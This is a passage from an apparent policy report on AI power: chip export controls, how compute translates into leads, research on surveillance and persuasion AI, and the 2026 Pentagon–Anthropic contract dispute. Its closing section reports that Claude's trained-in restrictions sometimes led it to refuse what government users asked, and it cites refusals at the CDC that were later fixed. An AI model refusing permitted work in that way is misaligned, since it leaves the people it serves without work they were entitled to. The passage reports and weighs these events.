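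The chain is also fragile, since a war over Taiwan could stop most of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. A war would therefore probably damage China's AI industry more than America's, though it could hold back both.

A government doesn't necessarily control the parts of the AI supply chain located in its country. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and distinguishes where a company has its headquarters from where the work takes place. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of the activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four activities, while its own companies hold one position.

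This distinction matters most when a data centre is in a country without effective checks on its rulers. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines recent American partnerships on AI with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from CSIS, a think tank in Washington, names both among the countries whose AI ambitions depend on getting more compute. If a host government seized a data centre, as Amodei fears, the United States could refuse to sell it more chips. That would make it harder for the host to train the next model. But if the host had also obtained a model's parameters, it could keep running copies until the chips wore out.

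### American export controls, step by step

In 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. It also restricts sales of the most advanced lithography machines, which China would need to make comparable chips itself. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, extended them to chips in other countries that were meant for Chinese companies.

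The 2023 rule didn't clearly say whether a Chinese company could rent chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and how data centres there provided computing power to China. In 2025 BIS abandoned the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled AI chip exports worldwide, and had nothing to replace it.

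Washington then loosened the controls on direct sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip two generations behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began to review these sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States. Each chip also had to pass independent tests in the United States and faced a 25% tariff on its way to China.

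Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related older chips to China in the three months to 25 October. In November it said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. The Chinese government was also limiting imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Controls on both sides of the border were therefore keeping chips out of China.

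On 15 November BIS (2026) announced a rule to close the rental gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give a Chinese company computing power above a set limit. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay under the limit by renting 500 H100s in each of ten linked centres. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company.

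The rule doesn't yet cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. It may also be open to a legal challenge. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the American law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such sales.

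Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills on chips to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for half a century. A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, was not included. The table lists the bills alongside the four ways China can get compute.

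| How China gets compute | Controls in December 2026 | Pending bills |
|---|---|---|
| Buying American chips | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips, and a ban on better ones | AI Overwatch Act: no sales of Blackwell-class chips, one generation better than the H200, for at least 18 months |
| Smuggling them | Licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Chip Security Act: exported chips need a way to track their location or monitor stocks |
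| Renting them abroad | The November rule | AI Overwatch Act: further limits on remote access. Remote Access Security Act: explicit legal authority for such limits |
| Making its own | Limits on sales of chipmaking machines | Match Act: pressure on allies to match the limits, and US permission for servicing restricted machines |

### Whether the controls have worked

The controls have not stopped China from developing AI. A fairer test of them is whether China has less compute and weaker models than it would have had otherwise.

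The best evidence that export controls work is how few chips China can make. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, and its manufacturer also can't buy the best lithography machines. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expected Huawei's output to fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, using assumptions it describes as very aggressive.

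These comparisons use chips' theoretical speed, which matters most for training. The speed of running a model is often limited by how fast the chip can move data from memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip in 2026 has less than a sixth of the theoretical speed of Nvidia's B300, but might cost half as much and move data half as fast. A dollar would then buy about the same memory speed from either company. China may therefore be less handicapped in running models than in training them, although Nvidia still has the advantage of better software.

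Chinese developers' behaviour also shows that they want American chips. One analysis found numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. ChinaTalk says the laboratories could only have rented or smuggled the chips. The finding is evidence that the controls leaked and that these laboratories had good reason to make the effort to get the chips. When the November rule came out, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent said it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

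Smuggled chips add a lot to China's computing power, but they are few compared with America's supply. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought into China chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in China. But Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to catch up with the big American companies.

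The estimates are so wide because there are no public records of smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The difference is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million in total.

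ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's compute and about a third of the compute it could use to train the most advanced models. The second share is higher because rented chips tend to sit in larger clusters. According to ChinaTalk, the November rule could lengthen America's lead by about six months if BIS enforces it. Chinese companies would presumably look for other sources of compute, so the effect could be smaller.

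The main evidence against the controls is that Chinese models are good. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, which means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. Heffernan, who compiles other organisations' figures, also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's overall lead is around six and a half months.

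Chips can still matter when the gap in quality between models is small. The Institute for Progress calculated that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese laboratories make up roughly half of that lead through distillation, which means training their models on the answers of better ones. If so, they are close behind partly because they can learn from American companies' models. Comparisons based on which chatbot people prefer may also miss differences in more dangerous skills. A joint American and British assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the latest American models.

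Better methods can also substitute for compute. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, mainly because its developers chose and cleaned their data carefully. Such techniques help a country that is short of chips by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. But the leader can use the same techniques with far more chips, so they don't necessarily close the gap.

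The controls therefore probably slow China down, but nobody can say precisely by how much, because nobody can observe what China would have achieved without them. They also give China a reason to build its own industry, although Epoch AI doesn't expect it to close the gap by 2030.

### Turning chips into months

Even a large advantage in compute gives a country only a short lead. If developers multiply their training compute by five every year, a country with ten times as much as its rival is about 17 months ahead, because compute takes that long to grow tenfold (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years). Doubling the advantage to twentyfold adds only another five months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years.

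Developers within a country don't share their chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says this is why having five times China's compute might put America only three to six months ahead. By its figures, Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10% and the Chinese developer DeepSeek barely 1%. If America had 70 units of compute spread evenly over seven developers, and China put its ten units into one project, each American developer would have only as much compute as the Chinese project.

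An authoritarian government might find it easier to order such a merger. A democracy could respond with its own merger to protect its lead over a foreign autocrat, but people at the top of the combined project would then have the exclusive access that Forethought considers a risk factor for a coup.

### How fast capability spreads

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July, AISI reported a gap of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

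An average lag can hide important differences, since an open-weight model may match frontier models on common benchmarks but still fail at long, difficult attacks. The lag could also grow, because open-weight developers may find it harder to copy models that companies never release publicly, or may stop publishing their own best work.

Capability also spreads more widely than power, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, but only those with enough chips can run ten million copies. An open-weight release gives a terrorist who needs one good adviser almost everything he needs, but it helps a small country that needs a million AI engineers to defend itself much less, unless that country can also get compute.

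### What a four-month lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. If a measure of capability, such as the length of task a model can complete, doubles every *d* months, a leader four months ahead has a model 2^(4/*d*) times as capable as the follower's by that measure.

| Capability doubles every | Leader's advantage with a four-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times |
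| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |

The follower is behind by the same length of time in every row, but at the fastest pace that delay could decide a war. This is why some people expect a runaway lead once AI does much of the work of improving AI. A better model would speed up research, which would produce a still better model, and a lead of a few months would amount to more and more progress.

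Suppose capability first doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. Four months in, a leader with a four-month lead is about 1.6 times as capable as the follower. The ratio is about six after 25 months and about 150 after 29 months, although the follower is still only four months behind. The doubling times add up to only 30 months, at which point capability would be infinite. That is impossible, so something would have to slow the growth first, and the argument depends on how far capability gets before that happens.

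If each doubling in the same example instead takes 25% longer than the last, the leader's advantage shrinks from 1.6 times to 1.3 after 25 months. This could happen even with AI doing most of the research, because the easy improvements come first and later ones take more work. If a new model triples the amount of research a company can do, but the next improvement of the same size needs four times as much research, progress slows down. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so most of a million AI researchers would have to wait if there were only enough compute for 1,000 experiments at a time.

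Progress has been fast. AISI's estimate of the doubling time on cyber tasks fell from eight months to 4.7, which raised the estimated advantage from a four-month lead on those tasks from a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. At METR's doubling time of about three months for software and research tasks, the same lead would give an advantage of a factor of 2.5.

But the faster progress could come from companies buying many more chips, rather than from AI itself. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have increased theirs even faster by taking a larger share of the total. Within a few years, they may use so much of the world's compute that theirs can grow only as fast as chip production. Production would be hard to speed up, because spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

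That will be a better test than any available in 2026. If models keep improving faster after the growth in developers' compute slows, AI's own contribution to research is a likely explanation. If progress slows along with the supply of chips, spending was probably the main cause of the earlier gains.

A runaway lead should also widen the gap between developers, but there is little sign of this between the United States and China. Since early 2025, the scores of their best models on Arena have ranged from nearly equal to a few per cent apart. This is weak evidence, because Arena measures which answers people like, not how well a model does AI research. AI could also have started speeding up its own development too recently to have had much effect. The 2026 evidence is compatible with such a speed-up, but it does not show that the process can sustain itself or that one developer is about to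 pull far ahead.

If it did start, compute would probably determine who benefited. A developer with the best model and the most chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments than anyone else, and it could keep its best models private so that rivals couldn't distil them. Its lead might then grow longer, and each month of that lead might give it a larger advantage.

### The power of those who hold the chips

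Scarce compute makes it easier to restrain autocrats, but it also gives great power to those who control it, including the five American companies that own most of it, the US government, which decides who else may buy it, and one chipmaker in Taiwan. If chips became cheap and plentiful, no company or government could easily monopolise AI, but no one could keep it from dictators or terrorists either.

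The November rule shows how a measure against one country can increase a government's power over other countries. Brazil is a democracy, but BIS put it on the list of countries that need licences for fear that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from another American law firm, explains that buyers with American headquarters can avoid the requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. An American company can therefore build a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. This may reduce smuggling, but it also makes Brazilians more dependent on companies under the American government's authority.

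Tracking has a similar drawback. Software that reports a chip's location can expose a smuggler in Malaysia, but it also lets the American government, and perhaps Nvidia, see where allies and competitors keep their computing power.

The officials who run export controls also need oversight. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that current law lets the Commerce Department block or allow exports of advanced chips without asking Congress. A single administration could therefore give away a lead that took years to build, or cut off a friendly country during an unrelated dispute.

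The AI Overwatch Act, a bipartisan bill, would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, so more people would have to agree before an administration could loosen them. But Congress answers only to American voters. A Brazilian hospital that wanted its own chips would still need a licence from BIS, or would have to rent computing power from an American company.

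## Evidence on AI surveillance, censorship and persuasion

Keeping advanced chips from an autocrat would not stop him from watching his own people. Researchers have begun to measure whether such surveillance keeps autocrats in power. Much of their data comes from China, and from older tools such as facial recognition, police databases and street cameras.

### Unrest and facial recognition in China

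In *AI-tocracy*, the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues examined whether Chinese police buy facial recognition to control unrest, and whether the technology works. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. They also searched nearly three million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

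Police bought more software after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a city and the counties around it) rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, police purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest. Something else, such as an economic slump, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers looked separately at unrest that depended on the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a given city protest too, and thunder gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. This unrest also led to more purchases, and the estimated effect was larger.

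It was harder to find out whether the technology reduced later unrest, because police buy it where they expect trouble. Cities with a lot of facial recognition could have more protests than other cities even if it works well. The researchers therefore compared how much unrest rose in different places when the weather favoured it. Where police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, such weather added about a quarter less unrest. Where they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it added about half as much. Cameras without the software made no clear difference, and neither did facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools.

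Although the weather is close to random, purchases of facial recognition are not, and police forces that bought more of it may also have recruited more informants, for example. The researchers checked whether past unrest, police hiring or local officials' hopes of promotion could explain the result, and found no sign that they did. The estimate is also imprecise. Given the margins of error in one version of the calculation, the true reduction could be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

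Even if the estimate of a quarter is right, most of the weather's effect remained. The researchers claim only that AI contributes to the state's power to coerce people, not that it is the main reason for China's stability.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small piece of evidence that AI lets a ruler manage with fewer people. But replacing some patrol officers falls far short of replacing the people who would have to arrest or shoot a crowd.

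### What the suppliers gained

Facial recognition in China seems to be an exception to a common view among economists that autocracy discourages innovation. They reason that a ruler can seize a successful company or block a technology that threatens him. Within two years of its first security contract from a place with recent unrest, a facial recognition company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Many of these were for shops and other commercial customers. Police contracts bring in money and can give a company access to huge amounts of video, which it can use to train other products.

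The contracts also roughly tripled a company's chance of starting to export, although only about 1% of the companies with them exported anything. Beraja and his colleagues describe a cycle in which unrest leads the government to buy products, the purchases pay for better products, and those strengthen the government.

The cycle may be weaker than it sounds. The count of new software includes major upgrades, and the researchers say most of these products were small advances. They found no sign that other facial-recognition companies suffered, but they couldn't tell whether the contracts drew engineers and money away from other kinds of AI. The advantage may also be limited to facial recognition. Police video is excellent for training systems to recognise faces, but it can't supply the enormous amounts of text and compute that a frontier language model needs.

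### Repression in place of welfare

Surveillance may also harm people whom the police never arrest. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) notes that a dictator can prevent unrest either by jailing likely organisers or by keeping everyone else content. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 residents would organise a protest if they could. A ruler who can't identify them might spend £100 on services for each resident, or £1 million in total, so that few people would follow them. If he can identify them and detaining each one costs £2,000, he needs only £200,000. Better information therefore gives him less reason to pay for clinics and pensions.

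Xu tested this using the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that China completed at different times in different places. The first phase connected population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a train ticket to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The next phase added street cameras.

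Xu compared changes in counties with the system to changes in counties without it. For example, if security spending rose by 30% in counties with the system and by 20% in the others, Xu would attribute the difference to the system. This assumes that spending would otherwise have grown equally fast in both groups. Xu found that the first phase raised spending on public security by 3.6% to 11.6%, depending on the statistical model. After the second phase, there were about ten more political prisoners a year for every 100 counties with the new cameras. The average was 13 a year per 100 counties.

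Welfare spending grew more slowly in the counties with the first-phase system, though Xu emphasises that it did not fall in absolute terms. These counties spent about 29 million yuan more on security and 31 million yuan less on welfare than other counties. After the second phase, counties with the cameras had 2.4% fewer hospital beds than expected, but there was no clear difference in the number of welfare centres or schoolchildren.

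Xu's findings call for some caution. The study had to identify which places finished the first phase early, and it relied partly on awards that the Ministry of Public Security gave to about 40 local police bureaus for excellent work. Bureaus that win awards may be more ambitious in other ways. The list of prisoners includes only cases that outsiders learned about. Xu also treats lower farm output as a sign of lower government spending on agriculture, but counties chosen for street cameras might have been urbanising faster.

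Most of the Golden Shield Project came before modern AI, so the study shows how much a government can do with databases and cameras. Xu also mentions a Venezuelan case involving even less technology, in which Hugo Chávez's government circulated a searchable list of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office. The people on it later earned about 5% less.

### Who buys surveillance AI

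Once a company has developed surveillance tools for one government, it can sell them to others. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, collected data on 1,636 international deals for such technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. The researchers then compared the buyers' political systems, grouping autocracies with weak democracies.

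They report that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance AI only relative to their imports of other advanced technology, such as robots. Mature democracies made more than twice as many surveillance deals on average, 18.2 per country compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. After adjusting for wealth and distance, autocracies and weak democracies were 3.8 percentage points less likely than mature democracies to buy other advanced technology from any given country. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about 0.5 points.

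China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, while the United States showed no such tendency. Chinese foreign aid didn't explain the pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had banned some sales to governments or police, but China's pattern was already visible before the first ban in 2018.

The timing of purchases suggests that some buyers wanted surveillance AI to control unrest. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, an autocracy or weak democracy was about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to import surveillance AI from China. Mature democracies didn't buy more in such years. Countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest also tended to hold less fair elections by the end of the period.

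Beraja and colleagues do not claim that the technology caused this decline. A president who plans to rig the next election may buy cameras and weapons and harass the opposition at the same time, and they found that imports of Chinese arms followed a similar pattern. Countries that bought American surveillance AI during unrest had a similar decline in their elections, though that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's plans matter more than where the equipment comes from.

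The researchers also looked at whether autocracies and weak democracies later became consolidated democracies. Only one of the 21 countries that had imported a lot of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest became one, compared with five of the 23 that had imported little. With so few countries, this difference could be due to chance. If the six had been picked at random from the 44, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

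The deals come mostly from companies' announcements and news reports, so secret sales are missing. The researchers knew the value of only about 5% of the contracts, and a deal for a few cameras counts as much as one for a whole city. The data also ends in 2021, before governments could buy today's language models.

### Six systems under different governments

Trade figures show who buys surveillance AI but not how officials use it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) traces six systems from idea to everyday use, drawing on contracts, audits, court testimony, leaks and journalists' investigations. It looks for features that support authoritarian practices, whatever the country's form of government.

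| System | Use | What weakened control over it |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | Number-plate cameras in the United States | Private customers, police and the company share responsibility |
| Live facial recognition vans | Finding suspects in the United Kingdom | Police have wide discretion, and official guidance is a patchwork |
| SlimmeCheck | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
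| Lavender | Identifying military targets in Gaza for Israel | Analysts reportedly skipped most of the required checks |
| IJOP | Monitoring Uyghurs in Xinjiang, China | Arbitrary signs of guilt, such as changes in facial expression |
| Sfera | Paying by face on the Moscow metro | Russia's law on biometric data exempts the security services |

Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenient way to pay metro fares. By 2022, according to reports that the researchers cite, police had used it to detain 141 people for protesting. Some past protesters were arrested again ahead of major holidays, though they hadn't yet done anything. A harmless system can thus become a tool of repression without any new technology if police get access to its data.

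IJOP shows that AI doesn't have to be sophisticated to support mass detention. IJOP gathers information from cameras, phones, medical records and electricity meters, but investigations found that simple rules determined whom to detain. Better AI might make fewer mistakes, but the officials running IJOP evidently did not need accuracy to detain people on a huge scale, which weakens the argument that false alarms will hold autocrats back.

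Human review of Lavender's results was also a weak safeguard. The Israeli military says that analysts check whether each target meets the requirements of international law. But according to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds confirming that each target was male, even though the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

### How a scattered system escapes oversight

Sania, Ziosi and Barez found no clear pattern in the harmful features by type of government, although they had expected strong differences between democracies and autocracies. They found a difference between centralised and fragmented systems. In a centralised system such as IJOP, one authority is in charge and few others can veto its decisions. Flock Safety's network, which reaches more than 6,000 American cities, is fragmented. Its customers include businesses and residents' associations, which own the data their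 cameras collect.

No single body can easily shut down such a network or be held responsible for it. Federal agencies have used informal arrangements with local police and private citizens to get data that state laws would otherwise keep from them. Officers must record why they search the database, but many enter reasons too vague for an auditor to check. Sania and colleagues also report that the company can't detect when its customers misuse the system.

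Spreading power among more people or organisations protects the public only if those who receive it can block abuse, rather than merely decline to take part. When an order needs the cooperation of 100 people, each of them may be able to stop it. But when 20 organisations hold the same data and an official needs it from only one, he can ask each in turn until one agrees. If each would independently refuse an improper request 90% of the time, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Adding more organisations would make the data less safe.

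The comparison doesn't show that democracies and autocracies are equally dangerous. The researchers chose six well-documented systems rather than a random sample, and looked for features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it for later work. One important difference among the cases is that Amsterdam had outsiders evaluate SlimmeCheck, published the trial results and abandoned the system after audits found bias. It is the only one of the six that officials formally dismantled. Nothing comparable happened to IJOP or Sfera, and the researchers found little information about oversight of either.

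### Censorship and persuasion

The evidence on censorship is less favourable to rulers than the evidence on facial recognition. Yang's test on Weibo posts suggested that repression makes AI censors less accurate, because they are trained on what people dare to write. Facial recognition does not depend on people saying what they really think.

Persuasion could matter more than censorship if AI can change what people believe. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donations are better evidence than a questionnaire because the donors gave something up.

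However, a ratio doesn't measure how many people change their minds. If a canvasser persuades two people in 100 and AI persuades six, AI is three times as effective but still fails to persuade 94. The long-term effect depends on whether people stay persuaded. Suppose a government's chatbot wins over 6% of the remaining doubters every month. If nobody changes back, about 52% of the original doubters support the government after a year. If half of the converts return to their old opinion each month, support among the original doubters levels off at about 11%.

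Persuading someone to donate is also different from persuading them to accept a ruler who has jailed their brother. People know a lot about their own lives, many distrust anything that comes from the government, and they can talk to each other afterwards. But a state, unlike an experimenter, can try to persuade people for years, stop them from hearing the other side and punish those who disagree. Experiments under ordinary conditions may therefore underestimate how persuasive a state could be as easily as they overestimate it.

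A dictator would have trouble telling whether his persuasion had worked, because people who fear him would praise him anyway. Official persuasion has also sometimes backfired. Noema's *China's 'responsive' authoritarianism* reports that Chinese social media users have creatively mocked the government's online propaganda. That research covered officials' use of social media, not AI. A chatbot that adapts to each user might be harder to mock, because no two people would see the same message.

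### How people adapt and resist

Surveillance seems to discourage people from taking part in politics. Xu reached this conclusion in later work using experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion, according to Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022). Xu adds that digital surveillance is so unobtrusive that it can spread quickly with little resistance.

The effect may not last. Chen and Zhan's *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?* argues that people in China follow everyday rules more carefully when they know they are being watched, but that this wears off as they get used to it and learn how risky disobedience really is. Xu's earlier data may show something similar, since by 2017 the number of political prisoners in the counties with new cameras had fallen back to the level elsewhere. Xu suggests that people may have learned to hide, or that the police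 had already arrested most of the dissidents. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, though the first would be far better for dissidents than the second.

Surveillance has also failed to prevent some large protests, such as those in China in 2022 and in Iran in January 2026. But cameras can still help the police find protesters the next day, as the detentions in Moscow show.

*AI-tocracy* cites several studies in which social media and other new communications technologies helped opponents too, by supporting protest movements and populist parties. These studies concern earlier technology, and their results may not carry over to AI. A phone network mainly helps people talk to each other, which a scattered opposition needs more than a government does. AI also helps whoever has the most data to analyse, which is usually the government.

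But outsiders can use AI to watch governments. To find surveillance deals, Beraja and colleagues ran language-processing software over 15,351 documents and had people check the results. To test how much the software missed, they read 206 documents it had rejected and found only two real deals. A newspaper could do the same with a leaked police archive that would take its reporters years to read. Such work depends on someone obtaining the documents and being free to publish. An exiled newspaper may manage both, but its readers still have to decide whether to risk acting on what they learn.

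### From today's tools to powerful AI

These studies support the claim that surveillance technology already helps some governments control their people. They are much less informative about how far this could go, because the Chinese data compares police forces that have somewhat more facial recognition with those that have somewhat less. That comparison doesn't show what would happen if every force had far more of it, along with AI that could read every message. The effect could grow, because the systems would cover places where people can now avoid cameras. It could also level off once the police had identified everyone who was easy to find.

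Comparing places within one country can mislead as well. If surveillance in one city leads organisers to hold their protest in the next, protest will fall in the first city and rise in the second, although the national total hasn't changed. The comparison would then overstate how much surveillance reduces protest across the country today. It would also provide little evidence about the effect of a national system, because organisers would have no unmonitored city to move to.

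The biggest gap in this research is whether AI could replace soldiers and police. In every case studied, people still made the arrests and could in principle have refused. The fall in police hiring suggests that AI can reduce the number of people needed for some tasks, but nobody has observed a government that could put down an uprising almost entirely with machines. The argument that AI will free rulers from depending on other people assumes that such a government is possible, and we can't tell from facial-recognition data whether it is.

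Future data could help if researchers tracked how many people a security service employs per million citizens, whether it can keep working when some staff refuse orders, and how quickly protesters find ways round each new system. A sharp fall in a country's security staff while its government survived larger protests would be a worrying sign, even if its cameras were no better than other countries'.

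## Whether developers and democratic governments can be held to their limits

If machines replace the soldiers and police who could refuse an order, the limits on a government will have to come from laws, contracts, company policies or the AI itself. The democratic-lead view depends on such limits, because a democratic lead would give great power to governments and companies that promise to use it with restraint.

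It is easy to promise restraint while AI is weak. A company that forbids armies to let its AI choose targets loses nothing if the AI can't tell a tank from a bus, but the rule becomes harder to keep once the AI is good enough for an army to want it. The most useful evidence therefore comes from cases where a limit had become hard to keep, and several arose in 2026.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic each demanded

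American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed the military some uses that the company restricts for ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI chooses and attacks targets by itself. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and couldn't directly see how the military used Claude.

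In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision, an objection that better AI might one day remove. It also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never considered when they wrote the existing rules, a problem that better AI would make worse.

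The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The argument was therefore mainly about who had the right to rule such uses out.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. He said that otherwise he would either declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second implied that it was so essential that the government had to force Anthropic to supply it.

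Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Under that rule, a firm that sold boots to the army would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

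### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose interference counts as a risk** | An adversary's | Any person's |
| **Court** | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |
| **Ruling** | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
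| **Position in late November** | Permanent injunction against the designation | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She said the government's behaviour didn't fit a genuine fear of sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had handled the negotiations, called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memo of 2 March. Two days later he emailed Amodei about new contract wording, saying they were "very close". The government also later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

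In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit saw the same events differently, holding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's opinions. The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. A disagreement over a military operation abroad had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training in such restrictions as a way to "manipulate" the product, whatever the company's motive. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

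Fairly little evidence supports the Pentagon's fear. According to Lin's ruling, the refusals that the government kept citing happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude, but Amodei confirmed before the ban that the company had no objection. Still, a commander might reasonably worry about a supplier whose executives raise questions during an operation.

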